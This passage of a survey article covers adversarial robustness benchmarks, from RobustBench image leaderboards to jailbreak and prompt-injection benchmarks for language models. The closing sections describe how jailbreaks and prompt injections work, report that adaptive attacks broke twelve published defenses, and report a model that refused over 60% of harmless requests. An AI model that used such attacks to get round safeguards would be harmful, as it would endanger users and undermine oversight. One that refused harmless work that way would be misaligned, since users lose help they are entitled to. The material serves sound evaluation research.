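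The ceiling is also uncertain. Two of the three formulas contain a term like $E$ that never shrinks, so their predicted loss must level off, but the third is a plain power law with no such floor. At $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the record run, and with images of FID 1.76, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50, while the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63. These losses correspond to robust accuracies of roughly 88%, 80% and 79%. Bartoldson's group considers the three methods to be in broad agreement. They do agree on how to divide a budget, but the power law's predicted accuracy is eight or nine points higher than the others', a gap about as large as the rise in the top score between late 2020 and 2024.

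Returns are also slow for attacks that are not norm-bounded. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the attack success rate, averaged over image changes such as masks and corruptions, falls only with the logarithm of the number of weights.

### People on the same attacked images

A ceiling near 90% could come from a flaw in the formula or a property of the test. To find out which, Bartoldson's group had three of its members classify the 2,629 test images on which its best network failed under AutoAttack, first the altered versions and then the originals. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can process images, also classified the altered versions.

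The people correctly classified about 64% of the altered images on average, and GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. Each person did at least 21% worse on the altered images than on the originals. Assuming that people would also correctly classify the 7,371 images on which the network succeeded, their average score on the whole test set is 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues see the closeness of 90.46% to the formula's limit of 89.8% as support for both results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because another of their formulas has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit to about 87%. Also, 90.46% is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because AutoAttack was looking for changes that fool the network, not the people. An attack aimed at human perception would probably fool people more often, and people would surely get some of the 7,371 images wrong. Bartoldson's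 group acknowledges both points and treats the figure as an upper bound.

More importantly, some altered images no longer seem to fit their label, although RobustBench's norm budgets are based on the assumption that they do. Bartoldson's group counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. A classifier that labels images as people do would therefore score below 100% on such a test.

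Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. These corrected scores are hard to use on a leaderboard. Bartoldson's group looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so removing them could only raise its score. Another network would fail on other images, and AutoAttack would change the images differently, so someone would have to repeat the human test for each entry.

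Some of the 727 may also have nothing to do with the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unmodified test images, and AutoAttack returns those images unaltered. If the group used AutoAttack's output as it was, about a quarter of the pictures in the test were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a few of which are blurry enough to puzzle people.

Other tests with people suggest the same thing but are no more conclusive for this budget. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), researchers altered 100 images under an ℓ0 limit, and at least 70% of 40 evaluators agreed on a new label for 55 of them. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, a lecture audience saw a road in an attacked picture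 of a house and a mountain in one of the sea. But the audience chose from a short list of classes, and the note replies to researchers who had broken the defense it discusses.

### The price in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually compare a new model with earlier robust models. Bunzel argues that readers also need to know how well a standard model does on the same task, because a robust model with 84% clean accuracy could be two points below the standard model or ten. He compared all 186 robust models in four RobustBench tracks with the best standard model on the public rankings for each dataset, and with a standard model of the same or a similar architecture. The table shows how many percentage points the robust models fall short on average.

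| Track | Robust models | Best standard model | Gap to the best | Gap to the matched architecture | Gap with exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 99.50% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 99.50% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 96.08% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 91.00% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

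The gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best standard model overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust. The best standard models have different architectures, and some were pretrained on hundreds of millions of outside images. Bunzel tried to correct for the extra data by also listing the best model trained without it, but that figure is identical to the overall best in all four tracks, probably because the filter missed some models that used outside data.

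Comparing models with matched architectures is fairer, but Bunzel found a standard accuracy for the exact architecture of only 90 models. He used a related architecture for 94 others and found nothing suitable for two. The popular WideResNet-70-16, for example, has no published standard accuracy, so he used the 95.34% of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. If the larger network would score higher, the reported gap on CIFAR-10 is too small. This may be why a robust model in the ℓ2 track appears to beat its standard counterpart by 0.17 points.

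On CIFAR-100 the error is in the opposite direction and more serious. Bunzel puts the top model's clean accuracy, 75.13%, at 20.21 points below its match. That implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10 and seems to have been used in the CIFAR-100 track by mistake. Bunzel gives 80.75% for a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The 13.96 points from exact matches are therefore a better estimate than 17.47, though they are based on ten models.

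The 8.52 points for ImageNet are the most reliable figure in the table because all 30 models have exact matches. The figure may still be slightly low, because for many architectures Bunzel used networks trained with an older recipe when better ones were available. His tables are also more reliable than his captions. One caption gives the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model as 64% or less, but the average in the table is 87.49%.

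The gap exists on all of these measures, but it did not widen as leaderboard scores rose. The 2018 network from Mądry's group had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, while Bartoldson's has 93.68% and 73.71%. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the average clean accuracy of robust models fell to 84.56% for those published in 2020, then rose to 93.16% for 2023 and was 91.42% for 2024. Added images explain much of this, since they had also raised both clean and robust accuracy for Gowal's large network.

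The remaining gap in clean accuracy is still large for anyone who has to use a robust model. Bartoldson's network makes 632 mistakes on the unaltered test set, compared with 50 for the best standard model. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap to that standard model on the main track, at 4.27 points. Better training methods have brought smaller gains. *Generalist++* (2025) reports raising the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48%, and its AutoAttack score by 0.92 points. The gain in clean accuracy closes only a small part of an average gap of 8.52 points.

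## 2018 to 2026: the dispute over small-norm threat models

Users of a robust model trade some clean accuracy for some protection against changes within the norm budget. How much that protection is worth depends on what the robust accuracy score is for, and researchers disagreed about this before RobustBench existed.

### Security and science

In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for studying defenses. The first is to stop an adversary who will attack a deployed system, for example to get a malicious file past a malware detector or an advertisement past an ad blocker. The second is to learn about a model's worst-case behavior, since an attack finds rare failures that random testing would miss. The third is to measure how far machine learning still is from human ability. Image classifiers are nearly as accurate as people on ordinary images, but small changes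 to those images can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing, so they apparently reach their answers differently than people do.

The score could therefore serve two purposes. One is to show whether a model would stop a real attacker, which requires a test based on what some real attacker wants and can do. The other is to show, for scientific purposes, whether the model still behaves as a person would on the worst possible input. That test can add noise to images even if no real attacker would, as long as people would still recognize what the images show.

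In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues call robustness to small-norm changes a "necessary but not sufficient" notion of robustness and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in a real deployment. They also list benefits unrelated to security, such as networks that are easier to interpret or to reuse for other tasks.

### Attackers with no need to hide

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the most detailed case against the security purpose in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), two years before the leaderboard. They reviewed the literature on defenses and found that well over fifty recent papers followed the same "standard rules", under which the attacker is given a random image from the data and may change it only within a norm budget.

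The group looked for a real attacker to whom these rules would apply. It sorted attackers by what their input has to preserve:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact look of a given image, so that nobody can tell the two apart | none found |
| The content of a given image or video | a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The appearance of a genuine input, whichever one it is | a banned visitor who disguises their face from cameras while guards watch |
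| A payload | a spammer whose email must still carry the advertisement |
| Nothing | a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition |

Viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border to see a pirated match, so a pirate has no reason to keep each pixel value within 8/255 of the original. Real pirates make large and obvious changes. Many attackers would like to be harder to notice, but they can make a visible change if an invisible one fails.

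Gilmer's group then went through the examples that defense papers most often used as motivation. In the best known, an attacker slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over works every time, takes no knowledge of machine learning, and already happens by accident, so the car's designers have to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can buy a spray that overexposes photographs of the licence plate. A forger who fools the cheque-reading machine still has to fool the bank employee who looks at the picture afterwards.

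Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, reached similar conclusions in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). They had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, and they write that the usual defenses "have not substantially improved the security of ML systems in practice". Most of the attackers who matter can't make tiny, precise changes to a model's input, and they aren't limited to such changes. Many weaknesses came from ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and improving each model's accuracy did not fix them.

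They also noticed that attackers, even those who knew the whole system, seldom succeeded on the first try. A system could therefore lock out a user after several suspicious inputs. Robust accuracy doesn't measure the benefit of such a lockout, because it assumes an attacker who can study the model for as long as necessary. The team does not name the systems and describes its experience in general terms, so outsiders can't check its account.

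Carlini and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited", but argue that it is worth solving first because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This argument works for an attacker who uploads image files, since someone who can change the pixels in any way can also change them slightly. It is weaker for an attacker who can only place objects in front of a camera and may be unable to produce such small changes. A model could be safe from that attacker without being robust in the leaderboard's sense.

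### Attackers who change nothing

Gilmer and colleagues also considered what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make this attack easier because they lower clean accuracy. An attacker who tries 20 random CIFAR-10 images has about a 73% chance of finding an error in the leaderboard's top network, but only about a 10% chance with the best standard model.

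Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with the others on this point and wrote his own subsection. He argued that in security, how easily an attacker can find and repeat errors matters more than how many errors there are. Against most undefended models, one gradient step produces an error almost every time, although such images are a vanishingly small share of all possible images. He thought researchers should estimate how often attackers will appear and weigh the two kinds of accuracy accordingly.

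This can be done for the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 network, which has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Suppose that a share $p$ of all inputs comes from attackers who keep to the norm budget, and that the best standard model, with 99.50% clean accuracy, gets none of those inputs right. The two models are equally accurate overall when

$$99.50\,(1-p) = 93.68\,(1-p) + 73.71\,p$$

which gives $p \approx 7.3\%$. If fewer inputs than that come from attackers, the standard model makes fewer mistakes. Gilmer's group shows a figure of 7.1% for a defense from 2018. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, which is wrong for a malware detector, for instance. A content filter might well receive more than 7% hostile inputs, but the people who send them would not keep to 8/255.

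### Lorenz's detector

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection, based on security. They argued that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so strongly that a simple program can detect the altered images, and tested this on an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 trained without any defense.

Their detector uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It passes only the strength of each pattern to a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. One version uses only the image, and the other also uses the outputs of layers inside the network. The researchers trained the detector on examples from each attack and then counted the images that both fooled the network and escaped detection. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results.

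| Attack | Fooled the network | Also escaped the image-only detector | Also escaped the detector with internal outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.08% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.37% | 0.00% | 0.67% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

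DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are minimum-norm attacks. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack is a poor stand-in for practical attacks, and that such a strong benchmark might hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

The detector caught plain PGD and the single-step method as easily as AutoAttack, so the table doesn't support a complaint about AutoAttack in particular. The difference in detection is between attacks that use a fixed budget and attacks that use as little of it as possible. A tiny change is enough to fool an undefended network, so minimum-norm attacks leave almost nothing to detect. AutoAttack isn't designed to keep the change small, because the score depends only on whether a harmful change exists within the budget.

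Lorenz's group also ran AutoAttack with smaller budgets. At 1/255, it fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 56.39% of images, and 18.79% also escaped the detector that uses the network's internal outputs, far fewer than for the minimum-norm attacks. The image-only detector did much worse on ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels. At 2/255, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image and 45.67% escaped detection, close to the 48.33% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. These results suggest that small changes are hard to detect from the image alone, whichever attack makes them.

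The detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 52.30 out of 100 on minimum-norm examples from DeepFool. If the test contained as many clean images as altered ones, that score means the detector flagged about half of each, which is no better than guessing. Under the same assumption, it flagged about 6% of clean images when trained on AutoAttack. A system that rejected those images would lose about as much accuracy on clean images as the best robust CIFAR-10 network loses relative to the best standard model.

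More seriously, the attackers in these experiments did not know about the detector. Carlini and colleagues had written in 2019 that there is "no justification" for studying such an attacker, and that beating one is a bare minimum. Gilmer and colleagues had explained why beating one is so easy. If the attacker moves first and ignores the defense, the attack always produces images of a certain kind, and the defender can collect samples and train a detector on them. If the detector comes first, the attacker can look for changes that fool both the network and the detector. Carlini and Wagner had broken many detectors this way in 2017, and Tramèr's group broke several more in 2020.

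Lorenz's group also did not test any of the robust networks that RobustBench ranks. On the best of these networks, AutoAttack finds no change within 8/255 that causes a misclassification for almost three quarters of the test images. A minimum-norm attack would probably need larger changes on most of those images, and these would be harder to hide than the changes needed on an undefended network.

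One part of the criticism still holds. RobustBench cannot rank a system that rejects suspicious inputs, even though rejection is a good response for security and a simple detector may stop an unskilled attacker who downloads a standard attack.

### Robustness to other kinds of change

According to Gilmer's group, Goodfellow and his co-authors on the 2014 panda paper had proposed norm-bounded changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. Whether it does matters for both purposes, since real attackers don't stay within a norm budget and a change doesn't confuse people just because it exceeds one.

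On handwritten digits, robustness to small-norm changes did not carry over to two kinds of larger change. Gilmer's group attacked Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network by changing only background pixels in the images. They left every pixel within two steps of a bright one unchanged, so every digit stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line at a random angle across the digit also fooled the network, in a median of six tries and without access to its weights. A norm budget large enough to include these changes would also include images of other digits, so a better score within the usual rules would probably not have helped.

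Changing the norm is a milder test. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to an image. With an ℓ1 budget of 10, an attacker can change ten of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values all the way from 0 to 1, or change every value by less than 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the second kind of change, so a network trained for ℓ∞ was not trained on the first.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Averaged over the norms, robust accuracy was 12.3 points below the models' ℓ∞ scores, and under the worst norm it was 23.5 points below. ℓ1 attacks lowered accuracy the most.

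The direction of the result is believable, but the numbers are shaky. Talluri, an independent researcher, used ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual limit, and ℓ2 budgets of up to four times RobustBench's, so part of the drop may come from larger perturbations rather than different types of perturbation. However, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks were older single methods, which may have missed some failures. The abstract also describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points in the results, and the table appears to list one model's score under the wrong name.

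Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most harmful attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This result depends heavily on the strength of the strongest attacks, but it fits the pattern.

The evidence is more mixed for image changes that don't come from an attacker. Croce and colleagues found in 2021 that CIFAR-10 models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on images with common corruptions and on similar images from other sources. Models trained for ℓ2 robustness did particularly well on corruptions. But models with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too, and models that do better on ordinary images usually do better on slightly unusual ones.

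Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to remove this effect by dividing each model's accuracy on altered images by its clean accuracy. Across 326 ImageNet models, they found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to corruptions, or between adversarial robustness and robustness to sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles. They also compared 11 adversarially trained models with standard versions of the same networks:

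| Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept under attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Share kept on corrupted images | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Share kept on unfamiliar styles | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Preference for shape over texture | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The differences for corruptions and unfamiliar styles were not significant. Multiplying the shares by clean accuracy gives a rough idea of what a user would notice. On corrupted images, the standard models classify about 54% correctly and the robust ones about 46%.

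Hesse and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD and the fast gradient sign method, though they report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack. One of their results is a reason for caution about the missing correlation. A set of 19 networks trained with a modern recipe, without adversarial examples, kept 47% of their clean accuracy under attack, nearly as much as the adversarially trained ones. The researchers suggest that the recipe moves the decision boundaries further from the images. Gradient masking seems at least as likely, since it has often produced similar figures. The same networks kept only 6% of their accuracy on corrupted images. Counting those trained with two shorter versions of the recipe, the sample may include 57 such networks. If their robustness is not real, they would hide part of any true correlation.

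The last row of the table is the best argument for the scientific purpose. The test uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Standard networks mostly classify these pictures by texture, while adversarially trained networks mostly classify them by shape, which Hesse's group considers closer to human vision. Adversarial training does not target this preference, so learning to resist small pixel changes also altered how the networks use larger features. It did not improve their recognition of objects in fog.

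### Did the leaderboards narrow research?

Critics often blame benchmarks for the dominance of norm-bounded threat models. Evtimov and colleagues complain that a benchmark score fixes the attacker's abilities in advance, while real attackers adapt. The timing counts against a simple version of this charge, because Gilmer's group counted its fifty-odd papers in July 2018, more than two years before RobustBench appeared. The group already found the primacy of a single metric "disquieting". The 2017 competition and the CIFAR-10 challenge by Mądry's group had already limited attackers in ℓ∞, and Croce and colleagues kept the customary budgets in RobustBench.

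Small-norm rules were also popular because they made testing easier. Since small changes are assumed to leave an image's label unchanged, an evaluator can test millions of altered images without asking anyone what they show. Gilmer and colleagues, who wanted researchers to use broader rules, acknowledged that numerical rules make follow-up work much easier. They proposed replacing the small-norm rules with families of harmless transformations, some of which researchers would hold back during training and use only for testing.

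The 2021 leaderboard entry counts come from Croce and colleagues, and the 2026 counts come from Bunzel's July tally for his comparison of clean accuracy.

| Track | 2021 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 63 | 98 | 35 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 14 | 38 | 24 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 101 | 186 | 85 |

Of the 85 additional entries, 83 are in ℓ∞ tracks, which raised the ℓ∞ share of all entries from 82% to 89%. Over the same period, researchers moved to more varied datasets and harder images but kept the ℓ∞ budget. CIFAR-10 fell from 80% of entries to 63%, and the ImageNet track grew fivefold.

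These figures count only leaderboard submissions. Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and cited work on rotated and recoloured images and on changes made inside a generative model. Researchers who worked on such changes had no track to enter, so the entry counts would be about the same whether there were many of them or few. Only a survey of papers published after 2020, similar to the one by Gilmer's group, could show whether the range of threat models grew or shrank.

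There is better evidence that the ranking gives little credit to other goals. Croce and colleagues point out that some listed models were designed for something besides robustness at the fixed budget. Wong and colleagues wanted adversarial training to take less computation, Sehwag and colleagues wanted compact networks, and Ding and colleagues wanted the radius of robustness to vary from image to image. The leaderboard lists such aims in a note under the paper's title but sorts by robust accuracy, so Wong's model appears near the bottom with about 43%. A model that gave up two points under ℓ∞ to gain twenty under ℓ1 would have the same problem.

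In 2021 the maintainers named several candidates for new tracks, including ℓ0 and ℓ1 changes, visible patches, several norms at once, and kinds of change that the model had not seen in training. They said they would add threat models once the community widely accepted them. But a public ranking is one of the main ways a threat model gains wide acceptance, and researchers have less reason to adopt one that isn't on a leaderboard. The tracks Bunzel counted five years later were the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tracks that already existed in 2021.

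## 2024 to 2026: ranking defenses of language models without a norm budget

While RobustBench kept its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tracks, much of the research on adversarial attacks moved to large language models, which write free text instead of choosing a class. Most of this work concerns jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it would normally refuse, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something the user never asked for, such as sending out private files. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work.

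Several people who had worked on RobustBench tried to build the same kind of leaderboard for these attacks, but each part of the image test had to change:

| Part of the test | Image leaderboards | Language-model benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | change each pixel value by up to 8/255 | write any text |
| What counts as a failure | the predicted class differs from the dataset's label | a judge, usually another language model, calls the answer harmful |
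| The attack | the same four attacks since 2020 | a changing set of published or newly written attacks |
| The model | a file of weights that anyone can download | often a company's online service |
| What a defense may cost | clean accuracy | refusals of harmless requests |

### Any text, and a judge in place of a label

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the norm budget because they don't have to preserve an original input. An altered picture must still show a cat for the label "cat" to be correct, but a model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the request is worded.

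Norm budgets are still used for language models that also accept images. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested such models with image encoders adversarially trained at ℓ∞ budgets of up to 8/255. Earlier researchers had hoped that longer reasoning would protect models, but it lowered the success rate of image attacks on OpenAI's o1-v only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped substantially only when the model already had some robustness, for instance from adversarial training.

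Using a judge instead of a label to decide whether an attack succeeded causes another problem, because the ranking can depend on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight published attacks against three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers in three ways. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Its success rate was 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read one model's 50 answers to this attack and found that 31 only repeated the request in English.

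Counting refusal phrases was clearly wrong in that case, but the other two methods also disagreed. A different attack scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model. Without a reliable set of human labels, nobody can tell how much of such a gap is error and how much comes from different definitions of a successful attack.

The number of attempts also matters, as it does against a randomized image defense. Nguyen and colleagues found that, on one model, an attack that led another by 32 points fell 50 points behind when they changed the search settings and limited both to five answers per request. AutoAttack avoids this problem because its definition fixes the number of steps and queries.

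### A changing attack on a changing model

AutoAttack depends mostly on gradient methods, which work much less well on text because a small step from one word usually doesn't lead to another word. People still often find better attacks than programs do.

Language-model benchmarks rely heavily on known attacks, which go out of date. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (*JailbreakBench*, 2024) tested a popular jailbreak prompt that succeeded on 90% of requests with one open model and on none with two OpenAI models. They think OpenAI had probably patched its models against the prompt because it was popular. If so, the 0% is weak evidence of how those models would respond to a new prompt.

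Companies can update their systems without telling anyone, and may put filters around the model that outsiders can't inspect. A researcher may therefore be unable to repeat last year's test of a commercial chatbot, but can still download the 2018 network from Mądry's group and repeat its test.

### The claim that the field is not making progress

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026; first posted in 2025) makes the most general case that these changes hurt the field. Two of its four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken many of the image defenses. The paper argues that the problems researchers now study are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and it checks six research areas against seven specific difficulties. Jailbreaks and prompt injection each have six of the seven.

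In their other examples, a well-defined problem also becomes vague. Machine unlearning used to mean removing the influence of one training example from a model, and exact methods for this exist. With language models, researchers want to remove knowledge of a whole subject, such as biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and no precise boundary separates the two. Membership inference means determining whether a particular text was in the training data, but a language model may know much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having been trained on the books.

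Prompt injection is a partial exception, because an evaluator can check whether an attack succeeded, for example whether the model sent the email the attacker asked for. But a realistic test needs a working environment with tools and tasks, which takes a lot of work to build, so many studies simulate one and let a language model judge the outcome.

Rando and colleagues call robustness to small-norm changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They worry that the field moved slowly even when it had a bounded attacker, a clear label and useful gradients, and it now has none of these. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard partly supports this, since the top score took six years to rise by about 30 points. However, that rise is measurable only because the test stayed the same, which is good evidence for their point about measurement.

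The subtitle goes further than the argument, because there could be progress even if researchers can't measure it reliably. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they believe the worst case has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack.

They also discuss the objection that the field has simply moved from an artificial problem to the real one, as Gilmer's group had asked in 2018. They answer that showing an attack works on a real system is useful for security even if "harmful" has no exact definition, but that researchers who want to understand the phenomenon should choose narrow, formal problems, as the small-norm researchers did.

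### JailbreakBench

JailbreakBench is the language-model benchmark most closely related to the image leaderboards. Five of its twelve authors had also co-written the RobustBench paper, and its website uses RobustBench's code. But RobustBench fixes the attack and restricts the models, while JailbreakBench accepts any attack and any defense and fixes the requests, the judge and the way of querying the models. Chao and colleagues left the attack open because they expected a proper test to need a different attack for each defense.

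The benchmark has 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is matched with a question about businesses that misused donations. To choose the judge, the researchers had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, then added 100 harmless examples. Llama-3-70B, an open language model, matched the labels on 90.7% of the 300 examples, while searching for refusal phrases matched them on only 56.0%.

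Developers may not use the judge while building an attack or defense. They must submit their attack prompts so that others can repeat the test. The maintainers flag any defense that refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests. There are only 100 harmful requests, so each one changes the score by a full percentage point, and small differences between entries mean much less than on RobustBench.

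In the 2024 results, three of the four attacks on Llama 2 succeeded on 0%, 0% and 3% of the requests, and the fourth succeeded on 90%. An evaluation with only the first three would have made Llama 2 look almost perfectly robust. The model also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, so part of its apparent robustness came from refusing too much.

Chao and colleagues tested defenses with the prompts that had worked on the undefended models, a shortcut for which Carlini had criticised DEEPSEC in 2019. They acknowledge that this may be the simplest possible test and that a proper one needs adaptive attacks. The strongest of the three main defenses they tested lowered the best attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 78% to 10%, but an attacker who knew about the defense might well do better.

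The project has slowed down since. In January 2026 JailbreakBench's website still listed the benchmark as version 0. SourcePulse's *jailbreakbench by JailbreakBench*, which tracks the software, showed in February 2026 that the code had last changed nine months earlier. The supported models are Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all far behind current systems. Hugging Face's *JailbreakBench* page dates the last update of the requests to September 2024. It still showed about 30,200 downloads in May 2026, so researchers apparently use the requests much more than the ranking.

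### A secret set of attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published a newer test in October 2026, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The attacks are secret so that developers can't tune their models to them and criminals can't copy them, but this also means outsiders can't check the attacks without special access.

One study tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests, first as written and then altered by eleven known kinds of attack. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The average increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, which implies roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the altered requests than to the originals.

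This can't happen in the image tests, which take the worst case for each image. The MLCommons figure instead combines all the attacks, a fault it shares with the 2017 competition and DEEPSEC. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may refuse because they recognise the style of a jailbreak, or may fail to understand the altered request.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

The clearest evidence on whether good benchmark scores hold up comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which re-tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It used attacks adapted to each defense and far more computation than the original evaluations. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

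| How the defense works | Defenses tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or reminders to the prompt | 3 | over 95% |
| Trains the model on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | 4 | over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Uses a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | 2 | 95% for one, every tested case for the other |

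The developers of one defense had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69% and the participants together succeeded in all. The researchers checked the successes by hand, since a program that searches for high scores may exploit the judge's errors instead of breaking the model's defense.

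These drops are much larger than most of those in the 2020 re-test with AutoAttack. The comparison isn't exact, because Nasr and colleagues chose their twelve defenses to cover different techniques. They also gave the attacker large resources, so the results don't show that a defense is useless against an amateur. Nasr and colleagues think detectors remain useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

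A check outside the model may protect better than the model itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine defense configurations for protecting secrets against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. Ordinary program code that inspected each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. These results come from only one attacker, and a program can detect a known secret far more easily than harmful advice.

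### The case for an imperfect shared test

Adaptive attacks still don't produce a ranking. Nasr and colleagues tested each of twelve defenses with roughly the set-up of its original paper, and they warn that the numbers aren't necessarily comparable across defenses. The results are therefore of little use to a developer choosing between two of them.

Other researchers have therefore tried to standardise the conditions. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) argues that studies are hard to compare because they use different attacker assumptions, query budgets and selection criteria, and it proposes five fairness rules. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds published attacks on shared code and runs them all under the same conditions. This should remove some differences of the kind AttackBench found between versions of the same image attack.

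Some evidence suggests that a fixed test can rank commercial models sensibly. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in July 2026 on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and 500 combinations chosen by experts, and counted how many worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area.

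| Model | Random combinations that worked (of 1,000) | Expert combinations that worked (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

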